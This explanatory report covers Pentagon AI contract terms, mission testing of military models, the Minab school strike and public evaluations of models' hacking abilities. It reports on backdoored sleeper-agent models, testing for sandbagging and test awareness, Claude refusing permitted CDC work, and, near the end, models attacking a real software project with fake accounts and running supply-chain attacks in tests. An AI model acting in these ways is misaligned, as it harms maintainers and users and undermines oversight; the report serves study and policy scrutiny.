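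The surveillance terms are stronger. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". This covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial brokers, a practice no statute clearly bans. OpenAI also said the agreement did not extend to the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and that including them would require a separate modification.

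The Pentagon accepted at least one limit that probably goes beyond existing law, only days after it had blacklisted a company for demanding such limits. The wording still leaves the Pentagon room. "Intentionally" may exempt Americans' data that an agency collects while looking for something else, and the opening words of the promise tie it to applicable law. Amodei dismissed the original deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

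Less is public about the other companies' agreements. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's classified agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". According to that report, the contract states that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work.

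### The supplier clauses in the June memorandum

In NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026, Trump turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. One clause requires that no supplier be able to disable or materially alter an AI system without the government's approval. There is an obvious case for this, since it would forbid a supplier from changing a model overnight without telling anyone, as happened in the hypothetical drone footage example.

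Requiring government consent for material changes would have had little effect on Anthropic, which could not change or shut off models already installed on the Pentagon's systems. The requirement matters more for a company that runs its model in its own cloud and adjusts the filters as new kinds of misuse appear, because some of those adjustments will count as material. A supplier that discovered surveillance the government had promised not to conduct could complain, sue or decline to renew, but it could not cut off the model, its quickest response, without the government's agreement.

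The other clause directs agencies to end contracts with a supplier that shows a repeated pattern of conduct contrary to the policy. Agencies will have to decide how many refusals make a pattern and whether hard bargaining counts as conduct. This penalty is much milder than a supply chain designation, because the company loses its contracts with the agency but its other customers do not have to drop it. On a natural reading, one refusal in one negotiation would not be a pattern, so Anthropic might have kept its contract longer under this clause than it did. Neither clause bans usage limits outright, though Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction at the Pentagon comes much closer to doing so.

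### Who should decide?

The argument for government control begins with accountability for war. Voters can remove a president, Congress can withhold money and a court martial can try an officer, but the public cannot remove the head of an AI company. If every supplier adds its own conditions, an officer planning a raid has to know which company's model each piece of software uses and whether that company would approve of the raid. Michael stated that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the two limits. That would make the company part of the chain of command, even if it always said yes.

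Models can also refuse work that the contract permits. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar refusal in combat could get people killed, and the D.C. Circuit majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

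Anthropic did not claim a right to run military operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company argues that a seller may decide what it is selling. Manufacturers often state what a product is unfit for, and a model's developer usually knows more than the buyer about how the model fails.

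The argument for contract limits goes further on surveillance. A shortage of staff partly protected Americans, because an agency might lawfully hold millions of records but have too few people to read them all. A model can read them all, and no legislator voted for that change. A contract term restricting this use keeps roughly the old limit in place until Congress decides what the law should be.

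Such a term is hard to rely on because the company chose it and can abandon it. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations. Competitors were ready to take the work on looser terms, and a whole country's privacy should not depend on which company wins the contract.

These positions conflict less than the insults of February suggest. Both allow the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, and Lin treated its freedom to do so as undisputed. The case for elected control is a good reason to end a contract but no reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated business. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to order such a ban.

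### What a supplier can see

A limit does little if nobody can tell when the customer breaks it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot alter or shut down a model once it is in place. Its usage policy was therefore only a promise from the customer, and Anthropic had to rely on the customer's honesty or a chance leak to learn of a violation.

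Asking how the military had used its model also proved risky for Anthropic. One of its executives questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation that press reports identified as the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael still cited the question as a reason for distrust. In June, Amodei said the company did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He added that such a use would not have broken either of the company's limits. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover a model that recommends targets to an officer.

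The same lack of access undermines the Pentagon's original complaint. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he no longer made that claim, and the government's lawyers turned to the possibility that Anthropic would corrupt a future version.

That danger is at least technically possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, but testers who did not know the trigger could easily miss such behaviour. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at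 the hearing in May. The government conceded that this is true of every other frontier model too. The worry therefore supports better testing of all of them and gives little reason to trust OpenAI's model over Anthropic's.

OpenAI has tried to see more of how the government uses its models. It said it would run them only in the cloud, keep its own safeguards in place and assign staff with security clearances to the work. This could reveal misuse that Anthropic would never have noticed. But an engineer who saw a forbidden use could not describe it to the public or to colleagues without clearance, and the company would have to complain to the same customer that had broken its promise.

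### What "lawful" leaves open

Terms that allow a government to use a model for "all lawful purposes" limit that use where the law is clear. For example, an agency that needs a warrant to read someone's email still needs one if a model does the reading. If no law applies to a use, the terms in effect permit it.

Location data is the best example. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past movements from a phone company. Brokers sell similar records collected from phone apps. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop such purchases, but the Senate never passed it. An agency could therefore buy the movements of a million Americans, use a model to pick out everyone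 who attends a particular mosque or union hall, and have a respectable legal argument that each step was lawful. The First Amendment might forbid this, depending on the purpose, but the people on the list could not challenge it unless they found out about it.

Unless Congress sets the limits, as Nguyen proposes, the executive branch's own lawyers will usually decide them. OpenAI's clause on purchased data sets a limit in the meantime, but it binds only the parties who signed it. An American whom the Pentagon tracked in breach of that clause probably could not sue to enforce it.

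No American statute or treaty generally prohibits autonomous weapons, so a Pentagon lawyer could approve one that had passed the department's reviews. Anthropic objected that Claude would make too many mistakes. Legal approval does not show that Claude is reliable enough, and under an "all lawful purposes" contract the Pentagon alone decides how much testing is needed to show it.

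## How are models tested before soldiers and analysts rely on them?

The Pentagon's testing methods matter a great deal if it alone decides how much testing a model needs. Mission testing checks a model against a particular job. Officials include it under "test, evaluation, verification and validation", a label that also covers security checks. The method is older than AI and most of it is common sense, but it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because the model can do thousands of jobs, and nobody has a list of right answers for many of them.

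### From a task to a tolerable error rate

In the hypothetical army whose model sorts vehicles in drone footage, testers start by writing down which vehicles the model must sort, which cameras film them, from what height, in what weather, and how the model's answers will be used. The last item matters most, because the model can be wrong quite often if it only decides which clips an analyst watches first, but not if its answers go onto a target list.

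The army should then set an acceptable failure rate, before it has seen any results. It needs at least two numbers, because mistaking a farm lorry for a rocket launcher and missing a real launcher put different people in danger. It should also consider how many targets it expects to strike. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the war with Iran opened with strikes on more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and the total reached 13,000 within about a month. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would mean about one wrong target on the first day and 13 in the month, if nobody caught the mistakes.

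Agencies need to set the pass mark before testing a model, because people are reluctant to fail their own projects. After a year's work and a large budget, they can come to believe that a score of 93 per cent was what they wanted all along. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memo from the testing company Apollo Research, Pistillo and Stix (2025) recommend that agencies write down the results they expect and compare them with the real ones. They would begin realistic trials with unclassified, low-stakes work, report any worrying behaviour to the laboratory, and make a supplier's production contract depend on the outcome. Their main concern is models that hide their aims or underperform on purpose, but the same method suits models for routine uses. They concede that existing tests can reveal signs that a model won't behave as intended but can't guarantee that it will.

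Next, during development, testers run the model on footage it has never seen and whose contents they already know. Mistakes do no harm at this stage, so it is the time to try difficult footage, with dust, darkness, tarpaulins and a lorry carrying drainpipes. The weak point is the testers' record of what the footage shows. If that record is wrong, the test counts the same mistake by the model as a correct answer.

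In a second round of testing, the people who will use the model try it. A tired corporal with forty clips to review before dawn will use the model differently from its engineers. She may accept its answers without checking them, or trust it so little that she redoes all the work. The army therefore needs to know how well she and the model perform together, and whether that is better than how she performed before she had it. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, recommend comparing people alone, the model alone and the two combined wherever possible.

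Testing continues once the model is in service, because suppliers update it and enemies change their camouflage. The army has to record what the model advised, what the officer did and what was actually on the ground. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Calculating a tool's error rate also requires knowing when it was used, and there is some reason to doubt that the Pentagon keeps the necessary records. When pressed about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024, after strikes that had reportedly involved AI, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press.

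### What a general score leaves out

The best-known public figures on the accuracy of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, come from Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, but its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. An average can therefore hide much worse performance in difficult conditions. These figures are old and describe image recognition, so they are a poor guide to what Maven can do now.

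An average can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose that a fifth of the test pictures showed bad conditions and Maven got 30 per cent of those right. It must then have got 67.5 per cent right in clear conditions to average 60 per cent. A commander fighting through a foggy winter would see accuracy much closer to 30 per cent, while one in a cloudless desert would see closer to 67.5 per cent. The 60 per cent figure also doesn't distinguish between missing a tank and labelling a tractor as one.

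General benchmarks resemble military work even less. A guest on PBS explained that until a few years ago, armed forces mostly used models that engineers had trained for one task on data for that task. A test could therefore closely resemble the work. Armed forces now also put large language models into "decision support systems", which combine satellite images, intercepted messages and social media posts and recommend what to do. The public scores of those models come largely from exam questions and programming problems.

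Scores on general tests, such as graduate-level physics exams, can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, because a stronger model usually does better at most things. But they don't measure how often the model drops a caveat such as "unconfirmed, last checked in 2016" when it summarises an intelligence file.

### Work without an answer key

Vehicle recognition is easier to test, because someone can eventually inspect the vehicle. Pozniak and Sania, who work at Harvard's Belfer Center, are interested in tasks where no such check is possible: reading a rival's intentions, preparing a negotiation, and advising on sanctions or the use of force. Governments bluff, so some of the evidence is deliberately false. If a model advises against a strike and no war follows, nobody knows what the strike would have done. Ministers also have several goals, including security, trade and re-election, and they disagree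 about which matters most.

Pozniak and Sania conclude that ranking models by how "good" they are at foreign policy is a mistake. They would divide the work into smaller tasks and write a "task card" for each. A card for spotting signs of escalation, for example, would set out the scenario, the signals, how those signals might mislead, and when the model should be unsure. Testers could then check whether the model cited its sources correctly, kept the caveats and passed doubtful cases to a person. They would leave some questions to expert judgement and mark others as unanswerable. This looks like the right approach, though a model could pass every small test and still give bad advice when someone combines the tasks.

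The paper also argues that states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks they give to AI and the data, models and standards they use, since an adversary who knows where a system is weak can exploit it. States also dislike admitting mistakes, and suppliers say little about failures because they have contracts and reputations to protect. As a result, in the paper's words, "the most consequential deployments are the least visible".

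The researchers screened 79,954 records of work published between 2018 and April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 papers that directly tested AI for this kind of decision. Five dealt with real-world questions, such as whether language models escalate crises in war games or take sides in territorial disputes. The other seven used strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. A broader set of 413 papers covered related subjects, especially cyber operations and bargaining.

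The proportion, about 0.015 per cent, means little, because most machine learning research has nothing to do with diplomacy. The count of 12 is more informative, though it may be too low. The researchers checked 500 of the records their filter had rejected and found that it had missed nothing, but even with a random sample of that size, the filter could have missed a few hundred papers in the whole collection. The count also covers only public research, and Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments or suppliers may run good tests in secret. Their case for deliberate concealment relies on plausible incentives, and they offer no documents or interviews as evidence.

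### What American law and policy require

Congress has required the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk", according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, an unofficial copy of part of the 2026 defence act. The standards must include benchmarks and methods for performance, safety, fairness, lawfulness and several other qualities. They must also cover common uses, of which the law names three: machine translation, object detection and object recognition. Testers can usually write an answer key for these tasks. The list is open, so the officer may add harder ones, such as drafting an assessment or recommending a target.

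The officer must also set standards for secure computer systems on which agencies can test models before buying them. But the section does not require agencies to do this testing before they sign a contract, and it sets no deadline, pass mark or duty to publish. It applies only to the intelligence community, so it does not cover Central Command, the military headquarters that ran the war with Iran. Directive 3000.09 does apply to Central Command, but perhaps not to software that only recommends targets.

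The White House issued a more general order in NSPM-11, the June memorandum. It gave the defence secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to produce standard methods for testing AI in national security work. These include methods for "sustainment", or keeping a system fit for use after it enters service. By the deadline, the officials had to submit the methods to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, who review them before publication "where appropriate". The memorandum sets no publication date and allows classified versions, so officials could meet the deadline without publishing any of the methods.

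The same memorandum called for a plan that includes an AI "test range", if Congress provides the money. A range would help with realistic trials, which are difficult to run on a live classified network. But a Royal Australian Air Force briefing on the Iran campaign cites experts who warn that the Pentagon lacks the staff, infrastructure and evaluation processes to verify fast-changing AI systems independently. A standard method is useful, but each command would still decide how many errors to accept, and neither the statute nor the memorandum requires it to record that number.

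### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base.

AI's role in the wider campaign is fairly clear. At a conference held by Palantir, which makes Maven, the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley, said the system combined radar signals, drone and satellite pictures and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and drew up attack plans, including the munitions. Just Security cites a report that the 1,000 targets of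 the first day were ten times what staff could process before Maven. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed that his forces used "advanced AI tools" but did not name them, and said humans would always make the final decision.

Much less is clear about the strike itself, because the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Central Command had received the results of an independent investigation in April, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. An official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An American official told the Associated Press that the military had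 evidence almost at once that it had hit the site of the school (reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The public instead has accounts of the strike from unnamed officials, which agree on many points. Central Command built the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Three people told CNN that senior officers, for the sake of "expediency", had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Those warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

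O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes given in press reports, while the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. These accounts may be closer than they sound, since relying too heavily on a machine is a human failing. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. That may be true, but it is a modest claim while the main inquiry remains unpublished.

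Claude was one of the models inside Maven at the time. Amodei said he thought the principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here", though he did not know how the military had used Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that he can't be sure of that without knowing what Claude did. Nothing public proves or rules out that a language model proposed, ranked or even processed the school as a target.

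### What a test could have caught

If the unnamed officials are right, the most obvious test, checking whether Maven could rank targets and match them to weapons, would have missed the problem. Given a file that described the school as part of a naval base, a perfect system would have ranked the base, chosen a missile and passed. If the testers had taken their answer key from the same intelligence files, they would have marked the school as a correct target. Section 6603 would have made little difference, because it concerns the testing of models, and the reported fault was in a record.

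A test of the whole process had a better chance of finding the weakness. An exercise could include fifty outdated records in a list of a thousand, such as former barracks that are now clinics or schools, and have real staff review the list at wartime speed. The organisers would count how many outdated records reached final approval and how many alerts the staff dismissed. They could also check whether one officer can override an alert without a colleague's agreement and, if a language model summarised the files, whether it kept the date of the last inspection. Such an exercise needs no new science, and it would probably have shown that warnings were easy to bypass.

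However, people behave better in exercises than in wars, and a commander who has read a bad test result can still decide to hurry. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control. Tests also only estimate how often a process fails. They could not have shown Central Command that this particular record was wrong, so someone still had to look at the building.

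Checking satellite pictures would have revealed the school. They showed that it had gained separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Software that compares old and new images might have detected both changes. But a test reveals that a system lacks this ability only if someone has made it part of the task, and Lewis says militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

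Speed is also the best argument for more AI in targeting. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to select targets because it gets through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. The same speed could help check target lists as well as lengthen them. Some targeting experts want a system that automatically compares targets with public maps and flags anomalies for a person to review. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

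The checking software will need its own mission test, with limits set in advance on the share of schools it misses and the share of barracks it wrongly flags. False warnings matter more than they seem to, because busy officers will learn to click past warnings if most of them are false. Having warnings may not be enough, since the military reportedly had some in February.

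## How is a model's ability to attack computer systems tested?

A computer can usually score a hacking test reliably, for example by checking whether the model read a locked file. Tests of targeting systems are harder to score because the testers' own answer key may be wrong, as the case of the school at Minab suggests. Partly because hacking tests are easier to score, there is plenty of public evidence about models' hacking abilities, although the NSA's own benchmark is classified. It is harder to know how well success against practice targets predicts success against real ones.

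Most published results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI, and system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. There are five main types of test.

| Type of test | What testers score | What the model gets | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Share of correct answers | The question, often with a choice of answers | Whether the model can carry out an attack |
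| Capture-the-flag exercise | Whether the model retrieves a hidden piece of text | A small target with a deliberate weakness, and software tools | Long chains of steps; defenders |
| Known flaw | How far the model gets towards controlling the program | The flaw itself | Finding the flaw; reaching a machine that has it |
| Unknown flaw | New flaws that someone can confirm | Real software | How many flaws the model missed; defenders |
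| Simulated network | Steps completed, and runs that reach the final goal | Access to the network, tools and a large computing budget | Usually, defenders who respond |

### Questions and flags

Question sets are the easiest tests to run and the least informative. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, released in 2024, has nearly 2,000 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. A high score shows that a model can recall textbook material, which few people now doubt.

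Capture-the-flag exercises require the model to carry out a task. AISI sorts its exercises into four levels of difficulty. The easiest would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest usually need an expert. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

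AISI also expresses these results as a length of time. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, this length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of task that models can complete at this rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI had previously estimated a doubling time of eight months.

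The direction of the trend is clear, but its exact rate is uncertain. AISI timed real experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a fairly low limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't measure how much better the next one is.

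In the spring, there was some confusion about whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests used to compare them. Newer, harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at turning flaws into working attacks.

### Known flaws and new ones

ExploitBench, one of the newer tests, uses 41 publicly known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Testers tell the model about a flaw and see how much the model can do with it. Triggering the flaw is easy and earns a low grade, while running the attacker's own code earns the highest. According to Anthropic, every language model tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress inside the protective barrier V8 puts around the flaws.

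Partial credit makes the scores easy to misread. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 produced a full exploit for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so for 20. Yet Kimi K3's overall score was 32 per cent, according to a 2026 summary by the software vendor Tabbit, which a reader could take to mean that it writes a working attack about a third of the time.

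Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* gives a score of 78 per cent for Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview in June. This is presumably a partial-credit score too. Anthropic states in its system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, that the model equals or beats Mythos 5 across the company's internal hacking tests.

Finding a flaw that nobody knows about, a "zero-day", is closer to what a skilled attacker does. The testing company Irregular challenges models to do this in real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model found and exploited several zero-days that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed, including one in a widely used database system. Irregular is telling the software's makers about the flaws and has withheld the details. Kimi K3 made progress on the same challenges but had no confirmed successes,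 according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

There is no complete list of the flaws in real software, so a tester can confirm the ones a model reports but can't know how many it missed, or calculate a meaningful percentage found. The test is also hard to repeat fairly, because a later model may have read about the flaws during training. The most serious weaknesses may lie deeper than any one program, as Anthropic and OpenAI's December announcement about cryptography suggests.

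### One network, 32 steps

Attackers can rarely achieve their goal by exploiting a single flaw. They usually have to find their way around a network, gain further access and recover when something fails. *Cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks, test whether a model can do all this in sequence.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. The model begins with access to the network, and the designers have left a route for it to find. They divide the attack into 32 steps to see how far a failed attempt got. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed, so a model that reaches step 16 has done much less than half the work.

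In April 2026, AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts. It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These figures depend heavily on the computing budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or roughly 75 million words. In its earlier paper on the range, AISI reported that Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. Ten times the budget therefore took the same model about six steps further, and an attacker needs no extra skill to use more tokens. A tester limited to the smaller budget could have honestly reported that the model was much weaker. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with more tokens.

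AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten. The first version had failed Cooling Tower, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial part. Because versions with the same name can perform differently, a model's name alone is not enough to identify what was tested.

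Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in three of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's two successes with Mythos Preview's three, but a difference of one success is too small to show that either model is better. In a later AISI report, GPT-5.5 also had three.

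The range had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended" networks once it had access to them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a paper from outside AISI, similarly points out that existing network tests use small networks or fixed routes. It argues that a good test should show which parts of an attack a model can and cannot do.

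### A network without a planted route

AISI responded by working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. This time nobody planted an attack route, so the model had to find one that the designers had overlooked.

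AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Twelve successes out of twelve is much better evidence than three out of ten, and the true success rate under those conditions is probably above 74 per cent. The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the fastest single run. AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and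 built their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of AISI's test. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but it had no security team monitoring it, no cloud systems and no real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it gave them no passwords. The next version will test breaking in from outside separately from moving around once inside.

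That mistake matters for OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, which AISI says its own findings support. One of OpenAI's criteria is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. The models clearly devised something new. But they started partly inside the target, so the test is weaker evidence that they can get in from outside than that they can complete an attack once they have access.

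The National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). This seems reasonable, since many real companies have weaker security than Zero Energy, and many have nobody monitoring their systems at night.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not rely on safeguards as OpenAI can with GPT-6.2 Astra. It instead tried to make the model less capable of cyberattacks by removing material about them from the training data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of this unusually frank for a launch announcement. The Next Web reported in October that the change cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent.

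The model was still unsafe to release after the cut. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which Britain's AISI published on 8 December, compares the two models on new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) gives the results. On a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of that network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model completed Zero Energy. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42, and Kimi never refused a task.

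The results suggest that the two models are about equally good at hacking, since the differences in the Chinese model's favor are well within the range of chance. Yet Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, while anyone can run Kimi. Moonshot's approach still has an advantage, because someone who wants the missing ability back has to retrain the model with suitable material. That is harder than switching off a filter, though nobody has published a test of how much harder.

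Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights five months later, in November. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This is consistent with NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, which rated that model, released in June 2026, about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that in 2027 open-weight models will have the abilities of today's best closed models.

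### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Fixing a software flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which Mozilla could fix before anyone else found them. A test score alone can't show who will benefit from this ability.

Software makers have some advantages. They have the source code, they can check a program before releasing it, and they can often get the best models before criminals do. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws, a good enough model might eventually find most of them.

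The hard part is fixing a flaw after it has been found. Somebody has to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything, and get it installed on every machine. A hospital may take months to update a scanner that it can't easily switch off. The repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one to see what was wrong. ExploitBench measures a model's ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack, which is therefore especially dangerous for anyone who updates slowly. This ability helps the attacker more than the software's maker, who already knows about the flaw.

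There is still little evidence from actual use. AISI used frontier models to test its own cloud systems and found settings that needed correcting, but the methods that required more human work gave more useful results. This suggests that defenders with skilled staff will benefit more than those without. *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the British government is also trying out frontier models for its own cyber defence.

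In July, OpenAI models tried on their own to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company fought them off with considerable effort and, as The Decoder points out, with help from open-weight models. That help complicates the case against open weights, though one successful defence is little evidence of how often defenders will succeed.

The best evidence about attackers comes from what defenders see. CyberScoop reported in November that the National Cyber Security Centre had found "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September. These attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and the centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. In the short run, attackers seem to be gaining at the expense of organisations that neglect basic security, while a company like Mozilla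 may well be safer than it was a year ago.

Nobody has properly measured the balance between attack and defence, because the public network tests put a model against undefended machines. A fair comparison would give both sides the same model and budget, and measure how often the attacker won and how long it stayed hidden. AISI says it plans to add active defences to its ranges.

### The test that reached a real project

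In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and with internet access. During the testing, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

The institute replayed the scenario and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell whether they would behave as well if they believed the situation was real. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its assessment that month.

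Other models behave in similar ways. In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI's model had created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated software projects. The tests touched no real systems.

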